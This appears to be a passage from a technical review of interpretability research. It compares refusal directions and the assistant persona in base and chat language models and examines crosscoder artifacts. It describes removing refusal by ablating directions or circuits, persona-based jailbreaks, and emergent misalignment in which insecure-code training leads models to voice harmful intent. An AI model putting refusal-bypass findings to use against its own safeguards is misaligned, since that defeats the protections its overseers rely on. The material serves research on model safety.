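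This account requires the model to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in chat models. The subtraction that produces a refusal direction normally mixes the two, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they lay closer to other accepted requests. The model seems to encode harmfulness by the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, whether it will refuse.

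Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering didn't distinguish the two. The team then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

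This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't. "No" is a refusal-like word, so a push towards such words would keep the answer at "No" regardless of how the model judged the request. When a reader of their post questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal tokens.

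The last token of an instruction can also confound harmfulness readings taken there. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, this token explained how far activations extended along the harm direction. If one set of prompts tends to end in full stops and the other doesn't, a difference in means will pick up the punctuation. Some signal remained after correcting for this. Among prompts with the same last token, models with the same training recipe still agreed fairly well on which prompts scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.74. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are also hard to attribute to punctuation alone.

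Because Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models, their results can't show when the separation arose. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found neurons in base checkpoints that already respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Post-training makes these neurons fire later, at the template tokens. Similarly, Reblitz-Richardson found that directions separating moral from neutral text in OLMo 3 had formed by the end of pretraining, and that supervised fine-tuning rotated them by only about 40 degrees, half the angle between the refusal directions.

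He also tested what refusal in the chat model depends on by swapping increasing amounts of the moral representation between matched pairs of requests. The more he swapped, the more the model's moral judgements changed, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once he had swapped as much as a single harm direction carries. Refusal in OLMo apparently depends on a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of the rest of the model's moral representation. The test used 42 pairs and one model, and a smaller check on Llama 3.1 suggested that its refusals depend on a broader range of moral content.

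Many base models refuse harmful requests selectively, so they act on harm as well as register it. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, those refusals depend on a direction that ablation can remove. Yu and colleagues make a similar case with circuits. They kept a base model's weights fixed and learned which neurons to switch off, so that a small group would refuse on its own and the rest of the network would comply. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, groups containing less than 1% of the parameters refused every harmful request in a separate test set. Removing these groups cut the base models' refusal rate on HarmBench to below 1%, while removing random groups of the same size had much less effect on compliance with harmful requests.

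Their method looks for a group with these properties, so finding one is less surprising than the percentages make it seem. Separate searches from scratch on the same checkpoint also found quite different groups. On average, two groups shared only 26% of the neurons that appeared in either one. If one model contains several overlapping groups that can each produce refusals, the question of whether the base and chat models have "the same" circuit may have no single answer. During safety training, the overlap between successive circuits fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints, even though each search started from the previous result.

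The most plausible version of the account is therefore that some base models already have a weak link from harm to refusal. Post-training would then make that link reliable and, at least in some models, move it to a new direction at the template tokens. Researchers could test this directly in a base model that refuses about half of harmful requests by comparing the requests it refuses with equally harmful ones it accepts, as Zhao and colleagues did with chat models. *HARC*, a 2026 fine-tuning method, ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to make a model harder to jailbreak, which would make little sense if ordinary post-training had already merged them.

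### More than one refusal direction

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of such prompts. In Gemma 2 9B's chat model, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusal.

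If vectors at large angles to one another can all make a model refuse, the success of both base and chat vectors in Kissane and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the vectors represent the same thing. Joad and colleagues also found that ablating directions distinguished them better than adding them did. Removing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests.

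Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one the model should decline because it can't know the answer, one it should decline as unsafe, and an answerable version of each. In six chat models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the upper layers.

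That unevenness may help explain the LLaMA 1 results. Its base direction often produced incompetent refusals, which resemble knowledge refusals more than Vicuna's moralising ones do. If base models have a similar shared component, a vector from LLaMA 1 could induce refusals without capturing what Vicuna relies on to refuse harmful requests. Son and colleagues' matched prompts could be used to check whether LLaMA 1's direction lies closer to its knowledge refusals than to its safety refusals.

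## Is the assistant persona already in the base model?

Refusal is one habit of what researchers call the assistant persona, the helpful, polite and rather cautious AI that a chat model plays by default. Base models can play something like it when a prompt describes it, as Pythia did when given Vicuna's system prompt. But a persona is harder to measure than refusal because it affects everything the model writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a chat model's default character from the others it can play, and checked whether base models also have this direction.

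### Building the axis

The team used the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from *reviewer* and *gamer* to *ghost* and *hive*. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what one thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Each model also answered the questions as its default character, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

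Chat models often take on a role only partly. A model told to be an economist may explain that it is a language model that can discuss economics. A second language model therefore sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play, and the team dropped the last group. They computed separate vectors for the full and partial versions of each role, as long as that version had at least ten responses. Each vector is the average residual-stream activation at a middle layer over all the tokens in those responses.

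This left between 377 and 463 vectors per model. The team subtracted the mean vector from each one and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among roles. In all three models, the first component had bards, bohemians or ghosts at one end and evaluators, analysts or consultants at the other.

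Lu and colleagues found these components without using the default character, then projected it onto them. It landed near the end of the first component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role, but well inside the range on the next nine. So in these models, the main way characters differ is roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

The Assistant Axis itself is a simpler difference in means:

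a = d − r̄

Here d is the average activation for the default character and r̄ is the average of all the full role-play vectors. The resulting vector's cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer in every model. The team recommends this version because the first component might not be about the assistant in another model.

Steering chat models along the axis changes their behavior. When Qwen is told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally says it is Qwen. Steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Lu and colleagues also tried "activation capping", which raises the projection on the axis to a set level whenever it falls below that level. This cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on standard benchmarks, so moving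 away from the assistant end seems to contribute to those answers.

### The same components in Gemma's base model

To test whether this structure exists before post-training, the team ran the Gemma chat model's responses through the Gemma 2 27B base model and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, compared with 0.155 for OLMo's refusal directions. Because the two models' first components have a similarity of 0.93, removing the base model's would also remove about 86% of any signal along the chat model's.

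They also report that the two models' vectors for the same role always had a similarity above 0.99. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because if the vectors are raw averages, they share a large part that has nothing to do with the role. For example, if that shared part has length 10 and each role adds a part of length 1 at right angles to it, two completely unrelated roles would have a similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. The components are better evidence because the analysis subtracts the shared part first.

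The bigger limitation is that the base model was reading text written by the chat model. A bard's answer differs from a reviewer's in vocabulary, rhythm and layout, and in partial role-play the text states that its speaker is an AI. Any model that predicts text well has to track these cues. The comparison with refusal is therefore not quite fair, because refusal directions are extracted before the reply and role vectors from the reply itself. The similarity of the role vectors shows that the two Gemma models represent characters in much the same way when reading. This is evidence that the axis is present in the base model, but it is only weak evidence of which character the base model would generate.

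### Steering base models with the chat model's axis

In the second experiment, a case of backward transfer, Lu and colleagues added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the activations of the corresponding base models. Since base models don't reliably take turns in a conversation, they gave the models the start of a self-description to complete. Three openings concerned purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to", "I exist to") and two concerned character ("I would describe myself as", "People would say I am"). They sampled 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength and used a language model to sort them into categories.

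Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers in supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and far fewer who described a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Other traits changed differently in the two models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

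This shows that later layers of a base model respond to the axis in a sensible way. But part of the response could be stylistic. In chat models, steering far from the assistant end produces mystical, poetic prose, so the axis must encode something like a contrast between plain professional writing and poetic writing. Steering a base model toward the plain end would reduce spiritual self-descriptions even if the model had no concept of an assistant. The increase in kindness is harder to explain this way. A useful control would be to steer with a direction computed from plain and poetic texts that have no speaker.

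Neither experiment shows that a base model uses the axis on its own. Researchers could test this by removing the axis while the base model continues a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then checking whether the replies become less helpful. They could also rebuild the axis from text the base model wrote itself. For narrower traits, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from pretraining checkpoints still steer the finished chat model. Similarly, *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Tülu models and found that persona effects generally kept their direction after training, although their strength changed unevenly. A model could become more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute.

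### When does the character become an AI?

Lu and colleagues infer from the steering results that the axis comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters in the base model, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI. Their results fit the first claim well, but the second rests on the absence of AI speakers from the completions, and the experiment was poorly suited to finding them. The prompts "My job is to" and "People would say I am" are phrases that people write about themselves. The categories for purpose included therapists, coaches, lawyers, nurses and parents, but had none for software, so an AI speaker would probably have gone under "other". However, the team drew up the categories after summarising the completions, which suggests that AI speakers were rare.

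Some base models can produce AI characters. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that the base version of OLMo 2 1B can play a chatbot that denies having feelings when a story calls for one. In 74% of the passages where this base model described itself as an AI in the first person, it was playing such a character. The paper distinguishes a character the model can depict from a policy that training has installed. This is close to the difference between a feature a model has and one it expresses by default.

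An experiment by Dumas and colleagues suggests that Gemma's base model had already learned an AI character, and that this character was ChatGPT. They progressively replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with the corresponding layers of the chat model, a technique known as model stitching. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt manner. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI" at early stages, and correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network.

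Their tentative explanation is that the chat layers represent the speaker as a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turn this into the chatbot they learned best in pretraining. If so, post-training only had to connect the default speaker to the concept of an AI assistant that the base model already had, and then change the name.

The observation appears in one footnote, concerns one small model, and comes without rates. A useful comparison would be the unaltered base model's answer to the same question, since it might also output "ChatGPT". The late change also doesn't prove that the last layers store the model's identity. Earlier chat layers may already carry the name "Gemma" in a form that the base model's last layers can't use or that they override. Replacing the layers from the top down instead would help distinguish these possibilities.

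### The Persona Selection Model

The most developed theory of how the assistant relates to the base model is in *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in its story. They credit the general idea to several earlier writers.

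One strict version of the theory treats fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning. If c is a possible character and the model trains on answer y to prompt x, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Training a model on an answer makes characters who would have given that answer more probable and others less probable. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only to write insecure code also starts saying it wants to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training data are evidence for a malicious speaker. When the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answers are no longer evidence of malice, and the broader misbehaviour does not appear. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, and said there were 38 US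 states.

Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant Axis as direct evidence for selection. (Jack Lindsey is an author of both their paper and the Assistant Axis paper.) They write that the same axis exists in the base models. This is fair for Gemma's first component but goes further than the Llama result, where researchers only steered the base model with an axis taken from the chat model. Marks and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a feature active on quotations from morally questionable characters controls emergent misalignment. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers weaker support. It found that probes for emotion work as well on base models as on their chat versions, and presents this as a prediction of the theory. This result can't separate the two accounts, because a model whose assistant had been built from scratch would still need to recognise emotions in text.

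Marks and colleagues acknowledge that even the better evidence may be biased. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later. If so, researchers will mostly find inherited features because those are the ones their tools can detect.

### Could the evidence have gone either way?

A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. If training on insecure code had left models well-behaved, supporters could have said that the model had correctly inferred a careless programmer, since most people who write such code are careless, not malicious. The commenter wanted supporters to make predictions in advance.

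An author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the vulnerabilities appear for no reason. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples include an unrequested command that lets anyone read, change and run a file. The commenter answered that real programmers do this all the time to get rid of error messages.

The conditioning formula shows what they disagree about. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious, and that a malicious one is ten times as likely as a careless one to write a given piece of insecure code. After one example, the probability of malice is only about 9%, which fits the commenter's point about base rates. After two independent examples from the same programmer it is 50%, and after three it is 91%. With thousands of examples, the low starting probability hardly matters. But if careless programmers write such code just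 as often as malicious ones, the ratio is one and more examples don't change the probability. The theory therefore can't give a firm prediction until someone measures that ratio, for instance by prompting the base model to estimate how likely each kind of programmer is to write the code. The bird names are better evidence for the theory, and the commenter conceded that they were harder to explain away.

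*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them, as one would expect if the assistant is a character too. But many of the traits were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. No character in the pretraining data is likely to have had that habit, so training must be able to add traits to a character as well as select one. The theory allows training to refine a character, but it rules out less if additions like these count as refinement.

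### Is the assistant one character among many?

Some differences between the assistant and other characters appear only after post-training. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites experiments in which post-trained models could recognise when they were generating text themselves, while base models could not. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, with heads for a probability problem about dice and tails for a script to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same preference for the task Claude likes better appeared across 50 variants, but the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

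The assistant's preferences had thus spread to text the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into every character the model plays, or that the model itself has acquired the preferences. In either case, post-training changed more than which character speaks in the assistant's turn.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a related pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model answering as itself, playing one of four personas (including a janitor and a dog), and writing a story about a character. At early, middle and late layers, the default assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-played personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. At the middle and late layers, features that made the model behave more like an assistant when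 amplified were inactive in stories. However, there were very few of these features, and some of the gap may come from the story prompts setting a different task.

If role-played personas do keep a core of the assistant, the way Lu and colleagues built their axis has a blind spot. Write the default character's activation as d = k + u, where k is the shared core and u is the rest, and the average role-play as r̄ = k + v. The axis is then

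a = d − r̄ = u − v

and the core has dropped out. What remains is whatever the model changes when it puts on a costume. Since the core is absent from story characters, which are the closest thing in a chat model to what a base model writes, it may be the part that owes most to post-training. Finding the axis in a base model says nothing about it. A contrast between the default assistant and characters in stories would keep the core in view, and researchers could test that direction in the base model in the same way.

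Post-training can also produce a new behaviour without adding or altering a character. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, both characters are unchanged and neither lies, and training has added only a mechanism that selects which one answers. A researcher who compared only the characters before and after training would miss that mechanism.

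How well selection explains a model may depend on how much post-training it has had. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay critical of the theory, argues that reasoning models do something other than simulate a character, though it grants that Claude has kept a similar persona through reasoning training. A commenter on the Anthropic post expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the assistant until the distinction between the character and the model breaks down. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training will give models more chance to learn things from scratch, and cite a study in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles during fine-tuning. But they say the theory did not seem to get worse at predicting Claude's behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *The Assistant Axis* can't settle this yet, because Lu and colleagues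 chose models without reasoning training or, in Qwen's case, switched the reasoning mode off.

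## How can a crosscoder call a feature new when the base model has it?

Studies of refusal and the assistant persona start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. Crosscoders are meant to find the differences between two models without that choice. Each crosscoder latent has a separate direction in each model, so a base direction of length zero suggests that only the chat model has the concept. But in the original version of the method, the training loss often produces such latents for concepts that the base model also has.

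### One activation, two directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they describe as preliminary. A crosscoder can track features across the layers of one model or match them between models.

To compare two models, researchers run the same text through both and record the activations at the same layer and token, h_base and h_chat. The crosscoder then computes a single activation for each latent j:

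f_j = ReLU(u_j · h_base + v_j · h_chat + constant)

The learned vectors u_j and v_j read from the two models, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The same f_j is used to rebuild both models' activations:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j b_j + constant

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j c_j + constant

Here b_j is the latent's direction in the base model, c_j is its direction in the chat model, and the sums run over all latents. Because f_j is shared, the crosscoder treats two representations as the same feature if they are active on the same texts, even if their directions differ. A single shared latent can therefore represent a feature that post-training has rotated, but not one that is active on different texts in the two models.

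Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty like that of an ordinary SAE, but with each activation multiplied by the summed lengths of the latent's two directions. Without the lengths, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstructions by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

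A crosscoder trained on two models is essentially an SAE trained on their activations joined end to end, but an important difference is how the sparsity penalty measures a feature's directions. The SAE would use the length of the joined direction, √(‖b_j‖² + ‖c_j‖²), while the crosscoder uses the sum of the two lengths, ‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1, removing the base direction reduces the joined length from about 1.005 to 1. It reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1, a reduction about 20 times as large. Penalizing the sum therefore keeps pushing a short direction until its length reaches zero.

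*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), a follow-up from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, calls the sum a key design choice because it encourages features that belong to only one model, whereas the joined length does not produce them.

### From lengths to labels

The length of a single direction means little, since a longer direction with a smaller activation has the same effect. But both directions share one activation, so their relative length is meaningful. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure it with the relative norm difference:

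Δ_j = ½ [ (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖) + 1 ]

It is 0 when the chat direction has no length, 0.5 when the two are equally long, and 1 when the base direction has no length. The team labels latents by three bands:

| Δ | Label | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Base-only | Chat direction at most a fifth as long as the base direction |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Shared | Shorter direction at least four fifths as long as the other |
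| 0.9 to 1 | Chat-only | Base direction at most a fifth as long as the chat direction |

Latents between the bands get no label. A latent can therefore be "chat-only" even if its base direction isn't exactly zero. Cut-offs don't carry over between papers that use different scales. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides one direction's length by the sum of both lengths. A latent whose base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction scores 0.9 on Minder and colleagues' scale, but its chat direction makes up only 0.83 of the total length.

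### Three clusters

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths fell into three obvious groups: shared latents and two model-specific groups of between 4,000 and 5,000 latents each. The team assumed that the model-specific latents would indicate features "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning".

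They also reported that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable and that the examples they described were cherry-picked. For shared latents, the two models' directions nearly always agreed, but a few thousand had very low or negative similarity. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these existing concepts in a new way.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who also wrote *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, soon repeated the experiment on open models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from general text and half from chat transcripts. They found the same three groups, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model.

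One of the chat-specific latents seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. One of the base-specific latents seemed to fire as the assistant began to respond. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may need to replace outdated representations of user-assistant conversations. But two latents with such similar triggers could also be two halves of one concept that both models have. A reader proposed another explanation for base-specific latents. If fine-tuning made a feature always active, the crosscoder would absorb it into the chat model's constant term, and the latent would appear to exist only in the base model.

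The replication showed that the three clusters are not unique to Claude. But it used the same kind of penalty, so it couldn't show whether the clusters come from the models or from the method.

If the base model lacks a concept, a base direction for it doesn't help rebuild the base model's activations, and the penalty shrinks that direction to zero. Labelling a latent "chat-only" assumes the reverse is also true, that if the base direction is zero, the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this assumption can fail, which they call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

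### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose that a concept contributes an amount A to a model's activation on some text, and that the latent's learned contribution, its activation times the length of its direction, is B. In one dimension and with no other latents involved, training chooses the B ≥ 0 that minimises

(A − B)² + λB

The slope of this expression with respect to B is −2(A − B) + λ, which is zero when B = A − λ/2. If A is smaller than λ/2, that value is negative, and the best allowed choice is zero. Therefore

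B = max(0, A − λ/2)

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every contribution and deletes any contribution smaller than that amount.

With λ = 0.5, the penalty shrinks a contribution by 0.25, or to 0 if the contribution is smaller than that. The crosscoder can set the two lengths independently, so this happens separately for each model. If a concept contributes 0.24 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, the learned contributions are 0 and 0.75. Keeping the full 0.24 would add 0.12 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only about 0.058 to the reconstruction error. The base direction therefore disappears, Δ becomes 1, and the latent counts as chat-only, even though the concept is about a quarter as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

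The same formula gives these results for other contributions, again with λ = 0.5:

| True contributions (base, chat) | True Δ | Learned contributions (base, chat) | Learned Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24, 1 | 0.88 | 0, 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.24, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0, 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.40, 1 | 0.80 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2.4, 10 | 0.88 | 2.15, 9.75 | 0.89 |

A concept that contributes 0.24 in the base model and 0.30 in the chat model is only 25% stronger in the chat model and should count as shared, but the penalty makes it chat-only. Dumas and colleagues warn of this case, in which a concept only slightly more important in the chat model can lose its base direction. With contributions of 0.40 and 1, the base direction survives but becomes short enough for the concept to be labeled chat-only. Contributions of 2.4 and 10 have the same ratio as 0.24 and 1, but the penalty hardly changes them. The risk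 of mislabeling is therefore greatest for concepts that are weak in the base model in absolute terms.

This is a one-dimensional simplification. In a real crosscoder, many latents are active at once, their directions overlap, and the activations f_j are learned at the same time as the directions. A concept's strength also varies from text to text, while the length of a direction is fixed. If we hold the activations constant, the same calculation shows that the base direction shrinks to zero when the concept's average contribution in the base model is λ/2 or less. This average covers the texts on which the latent fires, weighted by how strongly it fires. The base direction could therefore be zero even if the concept is strong in the base model on some texts. For example, if the concept contributed 1 on a fifth of those texts and nothing on the rest, and the latent fired equally on all of them,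 the average would be 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25.

Researchers already knew about this effect in ordinary SAEs. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the same constant subtraction for a single feature and noted its similarity to the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty. In the small model Pythia 70M, their SAEs' reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations at every layer but the last. Weak features that fired frequently shrank the most, although their formula implied that how often a feature fires shouldn't matter. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also attribute a systematic underestimation of feature activations to the L1 penalty.

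*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests this more directly. It kept the set of active latents in a trained SAE fixed and adjusted only their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. This closed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by almost a quarter on average. The active latents were therefore mostly usable, but their strengths had been too low.

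In an ordinary SAE, shrinkage makes a feature look too weak or removes it from the dictionary. In a crosscoder, a latent can lose its base direction but stay in the dictionary because it still helps reconstruct the chat model's activations. The feature then appears to come from post-training, even though the base model has it. Its missing contribution remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

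### Why refusal is at risk

Features that post-training strengthens are good candidates for Complete Shrinkage, because their contribution may be below the threshold in the base model but well above it in the chat model. Refusal fits this description, since fine-tuning seemed to reinforce an existing refusal mechanism in two of the three base models that Kissane and colleagues tested.

In the invented example at the start, post-training widened the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction from 2 to 8. If we treat these gaps as the contributions A, any λ from 4 up to 16 would reduce the base contribution to zero and keep part of the chat one. The crosscoder's refusal latent would then look chat-only, even though a probe could find the same direction in the base model.

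The training text could make this more likely. Kissane and colleagues did not use Gemma's official chat template for their crosscoder because it often breaks the base model. With the template, the base model may represent a harmful request more weakly than in a plain dialogue, and a refusal feature it has could average below the threshold. Gemma's chat model also has generally larger activations. Minder and colleagues observe that this shifts the whole distribution of Δ towards the chat end, so even shared latents look somewhat stronger in the chat model.

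This argument is a reason to check refusal latents before attributing them to post-training, but it doesn't show that any particular one is spurious. A refusal feature that contributes strongly in both models would survive the penalty in both.

### Latent Decoupling

Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept out of the base model's reconstruction. In Latent Decoupling, the reconstruction includes the concept, but through other latents.

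The simplest case is a concept that is active on the same texts and equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent whose two directions each have length 1. When this latent has activation α, it adds

α(1 + 1) = 2α

to the penalty, leaving out the factor λ. The crosscoder can also use two latents with the same activation: a base-only latent with lengths 1 and 0, and a chat-only latent with lengths 0 and 1. Together they add

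α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1) = 2α

The reconstructions are identical too, so the total loss is the same and does not favor the shared latent. The penalty does not depend on the angle between the two directions, so the losses are also equal for rotated features. A crosscoder can represent a rotated feature as shared, but its loss does not require it to.

More often, the two models will use a concept on overlapping sets of texts. Suppose that both models use it on 60 texts, only the chat model uses it on another 40, and only the base model on another 20. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each set. With all activations and lengths equal to 1, they add 60 × 2 + 40 + 20 = 180 to the penalty. But the crosscoder can instead use two latents, a chat-only one that fires on 100 texts and a base-only one that fires on 80, for the same total penalty of 180. The "chat-only" label is then wrong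 for 60 of the 100 texts, because the base model uses the concept on those too.

Because the two solutions have equal loss, the dictionary's limited size may determine which one the crosscoder learns. If a concept is active on exactly the same texts in both models, sharing uses one entry and splitting uses two, so a shortage of entries should favour sharing. If the texts only partly overlap, the accurate solution uses three entries and splitting uses two, so a shortage should favour splitting. Post-training creates this partial overlap when it redirects an existing feature to new triggers.

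Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give refusal as an example. The base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while a similar feature in the fine-tuned model also carries information about the user's request or tends to fire with a related feature. They simulated such cases with artificial activations, giving each underlying feature some probability of being active in both models at once. When that probability was low, the crosscoder represented the features as exclusive to one model or the other, in about equal numbers.

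They were trying to explain why the two models in their real comparisons had almost identical numbers of exclusive features. Decoupling would help explain this, because every split produces one base-only and one chat-only latent, whereas shrinkage produces a latent only for the model in which the concept is stronger. But splitting can't be the whole explanation in every model, since Kissane and colleagues found almost four times as many latents specific to Gemma's chat model as to its base model.

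Minder and colleagues searched for split concepts in their own L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat direction and a base-only latent's base direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs were often strongly active on the same texts, as decoupling predicts. About 60% were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different occasions. In those pairs, the chat-only latent reflects a change from post-training, which gave a new trigger to a direction the base model already had. The search could find only one-to-one matches, so it would miss a concept that could be reconstructed only by combining several base latents.

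Spurious latents may not be the only reason so many model-specific latents are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's comparisons, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature is penalized twice but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive feature. An exclusive feature therefore has to carry more information to be worth including. In simulations, exclusive features fired more often when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. An uninterpretable chat-only latent could therefore be a mixture of several real differences between the models.

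### Limiting the number of active latents

Both faults come from penalising total strength as a substitute for counting active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed a way to limit the count directly in ordinary SAEs. For a batch of n tokens, training keeps the n × k largest latent activations across the batch and sets the rest to zero. Each token has k active latents on average, but complicated tokens can use more and simple ones fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others in its batch.

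Minder and colleagues adapted this for crosscoders by ranking latents according to

f_j (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖)

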